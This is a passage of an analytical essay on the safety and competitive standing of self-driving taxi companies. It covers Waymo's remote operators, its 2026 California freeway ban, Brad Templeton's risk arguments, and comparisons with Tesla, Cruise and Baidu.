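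But advice can still affect safety. Templeton illustrated his article with a picture of an operator guiding a Waymo onto a sidewalk to get around a blockage. Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon engineer who has questioned Waymo's safety statistics, argued in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that the company has remote drivers "in a very real sense", though they lack full control. If so, their qualifications matter. According to Futurism's *Splitting Hairs*, Waymo said that it requires them to hold a car or van license, checks their driving and criminal records, and tests them for drugs at random. That didn't settle Markey's question about whether they had American licenses.

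Peña had declined to tell the senators how many operators there were. Waymo's head of operations published much more detail later that month, as Futurism reported, so Markey's pressure worked on this point.

A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 had already exposed a different weakness. Waymo's cars are supposed to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a person. Waymo said its cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but so many requests came in at once that a backlog built up, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society suggested that such a backlog might be hard to avoid if a company treats each car as independent of the others. One operator for 40 cars may be plenty on an ordinary day but far too few when a blackout leaves many cars needing help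 at once.

### Construction zones and the freeway order

The most serious test of Templeton's tolerance for risk came on the freeways. *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026) reports 13 incidents involving construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area in April and May 2026. Waymo stopped freeway rides and filed a recall, which it carried out through a software update. It began returning to freeways on July 29, according to *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026).

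The problem came back, with at least eight similar incidents between October 1 and November 6, according to a federal recall notice cited by Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. Waymo updated the software again on November 6, and a few days later three cars drove into freeway lanes that workers had closed with cones.

On November 11, the California DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. It cited three cars that had entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame and another that seemed to be trying to get around Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, dates the Burlingame incident to November 5, but KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) puts it in the following week, which fits the recall notice better. A DMV spokesperson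 told KQED that the repeated incursions were "an imminent hazard to public safety" and that the restriction would last until Waymo showed it had fixed the problem.

Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt and nothing had been hit. It said it was working with the state to resume service, and it paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets to "evaluate our performance", according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. On November 19 it filed two more recalls, one covering over 4,400 cars for closed freeway lanes and the other for intersections where a person directs traffic. Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026) reported that the ban and the nationwide pause were still in force on November 30.

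Even if none of the 11 incidents that autumn hurt anybody, there were too few to rule out a chance of injury as high as about one in four each time. Waymo's crash statistics don't capture this risk, because they don't count cases where a car drives past a road crew without hitting anyone. This kind of error is also unusual for Waymo. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes and found that when Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were almost always too cautious.

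Templeton covered the order in an article whose title, as listed on *brad's blog*, ends "When Should They Do That?" His earlier arguments give some support to both sides. He had warned that bans are hard to lift and that regulators who insist on certainty cause deaths. But he had asked for leeway for small fleets that were still learning, and Waymo now has thousands of cars and had repeated the same mistake after two attempts to fix it. He had also wanted the DMV to do the job.

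Templeton's case for accepting risk is weakest on freeways. In 2020 he put the human death rate there at one per 180 million miles, less than half the overall rate, so replacing human drivers there saves fewer lives per mile. Waymo also says it has too few freeway miles for a comparison. An order that specifies what Waymo must fix and leaves its city service running seems reasonable even by his standards.

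### Who decides?

Koopman disputes the idea that a small fleet will reveal the dangers before a large one encounters them. In *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, he argues that new kinds of problems appear each time a fleet grows tenfold. At 100 cars, a company starts to encounter problems such as wet concrete and towed vehicles. At the next tenfold step, oddities that had happened only once become "continual incidents". Waymo's trouble with construction zones fits this pattern, though growth alone may not explain it, because the trouble also reflects Waymo's move onto freeways.

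He also objects that Waymo alone decides how much risk other people bear. A rider chooses to get into the car, but a road worker doesn't choose to have one drive through the cones. Templeton would presumably reply that road workers never agreed to speeding drivers either. That is true, but speeding is illegal, and a public agency decides who gets a license. Templeton's own comparisons therefore support having someone other than the company set the limit on that risk.

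Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, would accept much less risk than Templeton. He told Sataua that robotaxis would have to be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand. Templeton regards the public's horror of being killed by robots as a quirk that leads to more deaths if it keeps people driving themselves. He is right that a car only somewhat safer than a human driver would still save lives. But companies need public consent to keep operating, so they can't ignore that horror.

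Koopman's complaint is no longer quite accurate in California, because the DMV has shown that it can overrule Waymo. The complaint still applies to freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where Waymo stopped driverless rides voluntarily and can decide when to resume them.

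## How far ahead of its rivals does he think Waymo is?

Templeton ranked Waymo first in 2018, 2022 and 2024. In 2024 he put Tesla eight years behind it, meaning that Tesla had reached a point Waymo had passed eight years earlier, not that Tesla would need eight years to catch up.

### Judging from outside

In *Waymo is first, but is Cruise second, and how can you tell?* (October 2018), Templeton explained why outsiders struggle to compare self-driving companies. Most teams can get a basic car running within a year, and Google's team had driven 100,000 miles after two. A visitor can therefore be impressed by an uneventful ride but learn very little from it. Official statistics aren't much better, because each company had its own way of counting the disengagements (when a safety driver takes over from the software) that California made them report.

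Templeton looked for decisions that would badly hurt a company if it was wrong. When Waymo sent out cars without safety drivers in 2017, he guessed that Alphabet's board had to approve it and that the engineers must have had a good case. The same move is weaker evidence when a startup makes it, because a startup has less reputation to lose.

Templeton's *Robotaxi Timeline* sets out a series of milestones. A company takes out the safety driver, lets passengers in, and then lets in strangers who can film the ride and publish the video. Templeton treats each step as a clue to the company's private safety numbers. In 2024, he put Waymo's first trip with nobody aboard about six years earlier, or around 2018. Waymo opened driverless rides to the Phoenix public in October 2020, but in 2024 he thought it still hadn't reached the end of the timeline.

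His comments on the other companies date from about autumn 2024, since he describes Tesla's robotaxi as a plan for "next year" and Cruise as only on hold.

| Company | What it had done by then |
|---|---|
| Baidu Apollo | Reported more than 70,000 rides a week, with the largest Chinese fleet |
| AutoX, Pony.ai, WeRide | Roughly level with Baidu |
| Cruise | Stopped in the middle of a big expansion |
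| Zoox (owned by Amazon) | Some driving with no safety driver; rides planned for Las Vegas |
| Motional | Limited rides, always with a safety driver |
| Nuro | Low-speed delivery robots, never passengers |
| Tesla | Driver assistance that needs constant supervision |
| Wayve, Waabi | Video demonstrations, no published numbers |

### What eight years means

Templeton estimated that Tesla was eight years behind Waymo. He thought Tesla's software in 2024 could manage a few complete trips in a row, but couldn't drive 1,000 miles without several safety incidents. He thought Waymo had been at that level in 2014 or 2015. Those dates give a gap of nine or ten years, so his estimate of eight is rough.

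Tesla has since passed some firmer milestones. In December 2025 it was testing cars in Austin with nobody in them, seven or eight years after Waymo. On January 22, 2026, it began carrying riders there without a monitor in the front seat, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026). This was a little over five years after Waymo's public opening in Phoenix. By this measure, the gap narrowed by at least two years in a few weeks.

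That comparison is too generous to Tesla, because only "a few" of its cars ran without monitors, and InsideEVs noticed what looked like a chase car following one of them in a rider's video. It might be fairer to compare Tesla's rides with the driverless rides Waymo gave early riders under nondisclosure agreements before it opened to the public, which makes the gap closer to six years.

There is also some doubt about whether Tesla's robotaxis were really unsupervised. In *Tesla Deploys Robotaxis With Nobody In Them. Are They Unsupervised?*, Templeton called going unsupervised "the biggest and hardest step in making a robocar", but explained that a company can take it gradually, comparing the car to a student driver. The instructor may have a second set of controls, or just a brake and a hand ready to grab the wheel. A remote supervisor is like an instructor with sluggish controls, and a remote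 monitor can only brake, perhaps late. At the lowest level of supervision, the instructor sits reading in the back seat and answers questions when the student is confused, which is roughly what Waymo's remote assistance does.

Templeton suspected that every company, including Waymo, had monitored its first empty cars full-time with a kill switch within reach, and he thought it would be foolish not to. But he saw signs that Tesla was doing more. A photo of its control room showed consoles with steering wheels, and the company had advertised for developers to build remote driving systems. This doesn't prove that anyone was steering the Austin cars remotely, but it does mean that an empty driver's seat in 2026 may be a smaller achievement than it appears.

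Even an accurate estimate of the gap doesn't show when a rival will catch up, because that also depends on how fast each company progresses. Suppose Tesla was eight years behind in 2024 and then progressed twice as fast as Waymo. It would reach Waymo's 2024 position in 2028, but Waymo would have moved four years further ahead by then, so Tesla would not catch up until 2032. If Tesla progressed only as fast as Waymo, it would stay eight years behind.

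Templeton said Tesla might be quicker than Waymo was because it can use AI methods that didn't exist when Waymo was building its system. These include the transformer, the neural network design that Google researchers invented and that today's language models use. But Waymo gets new chips and AI tools at about the same time as everyone else, and Tesla still has to work through the same rare road events and build the same logistics. He also left open the possibility that Tesla's hardware may never be good enough.

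Other observers in 2024 also thought the gap was large. An analyst named Bishop told Fortune (2024) that Tesla could need "at least five years" to get to where Waymo was already operating, which would be late 2029 at the earliest.

### Cruise's long stay in second place

In 2018, Templeton wrote that Waymo was "without question very far ahead" and that people commonly named Zoox and Cruise as candidates for second. Cruise, which General Motors owned, planned to launch a service without safety drivers in San Francisco in 2019. Templeton called this the second-boldest credible plan in the industry, though Reuters had just quoted an insider saying that nothing at Cruise was on schedule.

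The plan turned out to be poor evidence. Cruise missed its date, and Shahan and Barnard (2019), in *If GM/Cruise Is Way Behind Waymo, How Does It Compare To Tesla?*, discussed leaked documents forecasting that by the end of 2019 its cars would be only 5 to 11 percent as safe as an average human driver, which means 9 to 20 times as many crashes.

Templeton had better evidence by late 2022, because Waymo and Cruise were both carrying the public without safety drivers. He wrote in *brad's blog* that they were the "clear" first and second. Less than a year later, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian and California suspended the company's driverless permits. Templeton still kept Cruise's place in his timeline, writing that it was "not dead yet" but would fall in time. GM gave up on the business in December 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, blamed the time and expense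 of expanding, along with growing competition.

Cruise oddly keeps second place with no cars carrying passengers, because the timeline records how far a company has got. The bigger problem is with what Templeton infers from each step. He wrote that a company willing to go without safety drivers must have internal numbers showing it was safe enough. Cruise took that step too, and one terrible crash doesn't show that its numbers were bad. But such a step is good evidence of confidence and only indirect evidence of safety, since a company racing to catch a leader may settle for worse numbers than the leader would.

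### When silence is evidence

Templeton's second test of Waymo's rivals is whether they publish their crash data. After Waymo published its Phoenix crash report in 2020, he challenged Cruise, Zoox, Argo, Tesla and others to do the same. If they refused, he wrote in *New Waymo data shows superhuman safety*, people should presume they were "afraid of releasing it for a reason". He didn't think they could cite trade secrets as a reason to refuse, since Waymo's report gave none away.

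A company's silence about its crash data is stronger evidence that the data is bad when companies with good data usually publish. Suppose half of all companies have good data and those with bad data never publish. If nine in ten of the good ones publish, a silent company has bad data 91 percent of the time. If only one in five do, the figure is 56 percent, barely above the 50 percent assumed at the start. In 2020, by Templeton's own account, nobody had ever released anything as detailed as Waymo's report. Silence was normal, so he presumed too much from it. A small company might also have driven too few miles for its crash rate to mean anything.

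Cruise is the best example on his side. In October 2023, according to Axios' *California suspends Cruise driverless vehicles in San Francisco* (2023), the state said Cruise had failed to disclose that its car, after running onto a pedestrian, had tried to pull over and dragged the person another 20 feet. The state already knew about the crash, so leaving out the worst part was much more telling than never publishing a safety report. Waymo is an example on the other side. In February 2026 it declined to tell senators how many remote operators it had, then published far more about them within weeks.

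The test is also fairly strong against Tesla. Companies must report crashes to the federal road safety agency, and Templeton wrote in the comments under *Tesla Earnings Call Offers Self Driving Updates, Similar Predictions* (October 2025) that "nobody else redacts like they do". "Why hide things if they are good?" he asked. Tesla's rivals file the same reports and hide less, so Tesla can't easily blame the rules or industry habits for its redactions.

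Tesla's safety record looked bad in the data Templeton could find. He counted three at-fault crashes, one with an injury, in about 200,000 miles of Tesla's Austin service, or one per 67,000 miles. For Waymo he cited an estimate of one per 2.3 million miles, a rate about 34 times lower, even though Waymo's cars had no safety driver. With only three crashes, chance could have made Tesla look worse than it was. But even if Tesla's true average over that distance was only 0.6 crashes, about the lowest that fits the count, its rate would still be seven times Waymo's.

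One reader, a Tesla shareholder, objected that there had been only two tiny bumps without damage. Templeton replied that a tow truck had taken away the Tesla in the injury crash. He added that a car with a safety driver should have no crashes, "even when your vehicle sucks". He overstates this, since Waymo's supervised cars had 17 real contacts in the 2020 report. But those contacts occurred once per 360,000 miles and included trivial bumps, and Waymo put most of the blame on other people.

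### The case for Tesla

Tesla's supporters think Templeton's timeline measures the wrong thing. In *Self driving cars are still decades away*, a thread on the Straight Dope message board, an anonymous poster answered his chart by arguing that Waymo could be stuck for years mapping one city after another in detail, for cars with about $100,000 of sensors. The poster said Tesla already had the hardware on millions of cars, so once its software worked, it would work in all of them and Tesla wouldn't have to scale up slowly.

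The price of the car is probably the best part of this argument. The Road to Autonomy's *Field Report*, a newsletter's account of a visit to Tesla's Texas factory, gives a target price of around $30,000 for the Cybercab, a robotaxi with no steering wheel, and a target life of 500,000 miles. At those targets, the car would cost 6 cents a mile. If the poster's figure for Waymo's sensors is right, the sensors alone would add 20 cents a mile over the same life, or 38 cents for each mile with a rider if nearly half the miles are empty. That would hurt Waymo in a price war, but it designed the Ojai partly to bring its costs down, and sensor prices may well have fallen since the thread.

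Tesla also collects far more data. Sacra's *Waymo vs. Tesla vs. Baidu* estimates that Tesla's cars drive about a billion miles a month, compared with 20 million for Waymo. But human drivers supervise nearly all of Tesla's miles, so those miles are more useful for training the software than for showing that it can drive without supervision.

Maps are a weaker point because, as Templeton argued in 2020, they cost a busy taxi service little per trip. He also predicted in his timeline that a Tesla robotaxi would have a defined service area like everyone else's. Understanding AI's *On self driving, Waymo is playing chess while Tesla plays checkers* similarly predicted that Tesla would find it needed a gradual rollout. Both predictions were right about Austin, where The Road to Autonomy found driverless rides in only a small part of Tesla's service area. Tesla has trouble with maps too. Another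 poster in the Straight Dope thread, who drove a Tesla, said they often had to take over because of map errors.

The dispute over sensors is harder to settle. The Cybercab has just eight cameras and none of Waymo's lidar or radar, according to Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan*. In 2022 Templeton discussed an interview with Andrej Karpathy, Tesla's former head of AI, about removing sensors. He granted that Elon Musk's motto, "the best part is no part", makes sense for a carmaker that wants to cut costs, but questioned it for a company that wants to be first with a safe robocar. That distinction seems right, because cameras alone may turn out to be enough, and cheaper, without having been the quickest way to build a safe robocar.

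If the hardware in the millions of Teslas already on the road isn't good enough for a robotaxi, those cars lose much of their value to Tesla's robotaxi plan. In *Could Tesla Run A Robotaxi With Human Operators Inside?* (2024), Templeton thought a real Tesla robotaxi would more likely need a new generation of hardware. A year later, Tesla was planning a "lite" version of its newest software for owners with older computers. So it looks unlikely that Tesla could turn all its cars into robotaxis at once.

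Tesla's service was still small in spring 2026. It launched in Dallas and Houston on April 18 with no monitors from the first day, according to EVWire, but with a very small fleet, and Sacra describes a mixture of rides with and without monitors. Musk didn't expect material revenue from robotaxis until at least 2027. In California, Tesla still put a driver in every car. In a February filing quoted on DSHR's Blog (2026), it argued that this made its service more reliable than Waymo's, pointing to the cars that had stalled in San Francisco's blackout. A driver can certainly get a car through a dark intersection, but a taxi with a paid driver is what robotaxis are supposed to replace. (Templeton had suggested such a service in 2024 as a good stepping stone.)

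Late in 2026, Tesla claimed that version 15 of Full Self-Driving, its driver-assistance software, had improved the rate of critical interventions 25-fold. Templeton's headline, listed in *brad's blog*, was "Tesla FSD V15 Offers Stunning Visualizations That Distract From '25x'". Without the old rate, the claim doesn't show how often the new version needs a critical intervention. If the old version needed one every 1,000 miles, the new one would need one every 25,000, or about once every two years for a typical American driver. That would be excellent for driver assistance but far too often for a taxi with nobody to intervene. If the old figure was 40,000 miles, the new one would be a million, and Tesla would be a serious rival to Waymo.

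### China

Templeton was less sure about the Chinese companies. He ranked Baidu first among them because of its fleet and reported rides, but admitted that he had no accurate information on its safety and that news in China "works differently". His openness test would suggest presuming that Baidu's numbers were bad, but he didn't. That was sensible, but it means he ranked Baidu by size. By 2025, in articles that DSHR's Blog (2025) quotes, he was reporting that Waymo gave 200,000 driverless rides a week and that Baidu was the dominant company among several giving such rides in China.

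On the evening of March 31, 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in traffic in Wuhan. One passenger was stuck on an elevated ring road, and a 20-minute trip took nearly two hours, according to Jiemian News' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*. Calls to customer service went unanswered, and after half an hour a recorded message gave a "network issue" as the cause. No injuries were reported, though videos showed other vehicles running into some of the stopped cars. Baidu had more than 1,000 cars in the city, according to Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026), so perhaps a tenth of them failed.

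Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) reported that the authorities then suspended new robotaxi licenses and stopped companies from adding cars. It called Waymo's trouble in San Francisco similar but less dramatic. Waymo had been dealing with a large power cut, and it later explained what had gone wrong, but Baidu had made no public statement when Jiemian published its story. A few days' silence proves little, since a company may need time to investigate, but outsiders couldn't tell whether the fault was a rare accident or a weakness in the whole system.

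Baidu soon regained its standing after the failure. Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (2026) describes an index of self-driving companies that the research firm Autnmy AI launched in June 2026. The index put Waymo clearly first, with three Chinese companies, including Baidu, closer to it than Tesla or Zoox. That is close to Templeton's order from 2024. The agreement is some evidence for that order, though both rankings probably reward the same visible things, such as fleets and driverless rides. The index also uses a proprietary algorithm, so outsiders can't check how it weighs them, though they can dispute Templeton's milestones.

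Neither ranking can show how Waymo and Baidu would compare on the same streets. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who rode in both companies' cars in early 2025, warned in *Comparing Robotaxis* that Wuhan and San Francisco differ so much in density, roads and driving behavior that some direct comparisons are difficult. Templeton therefore has much better support for placing Waymo ahead of Tesla, which runs in some of the same American cities, than for placing it ahead of Baidu.
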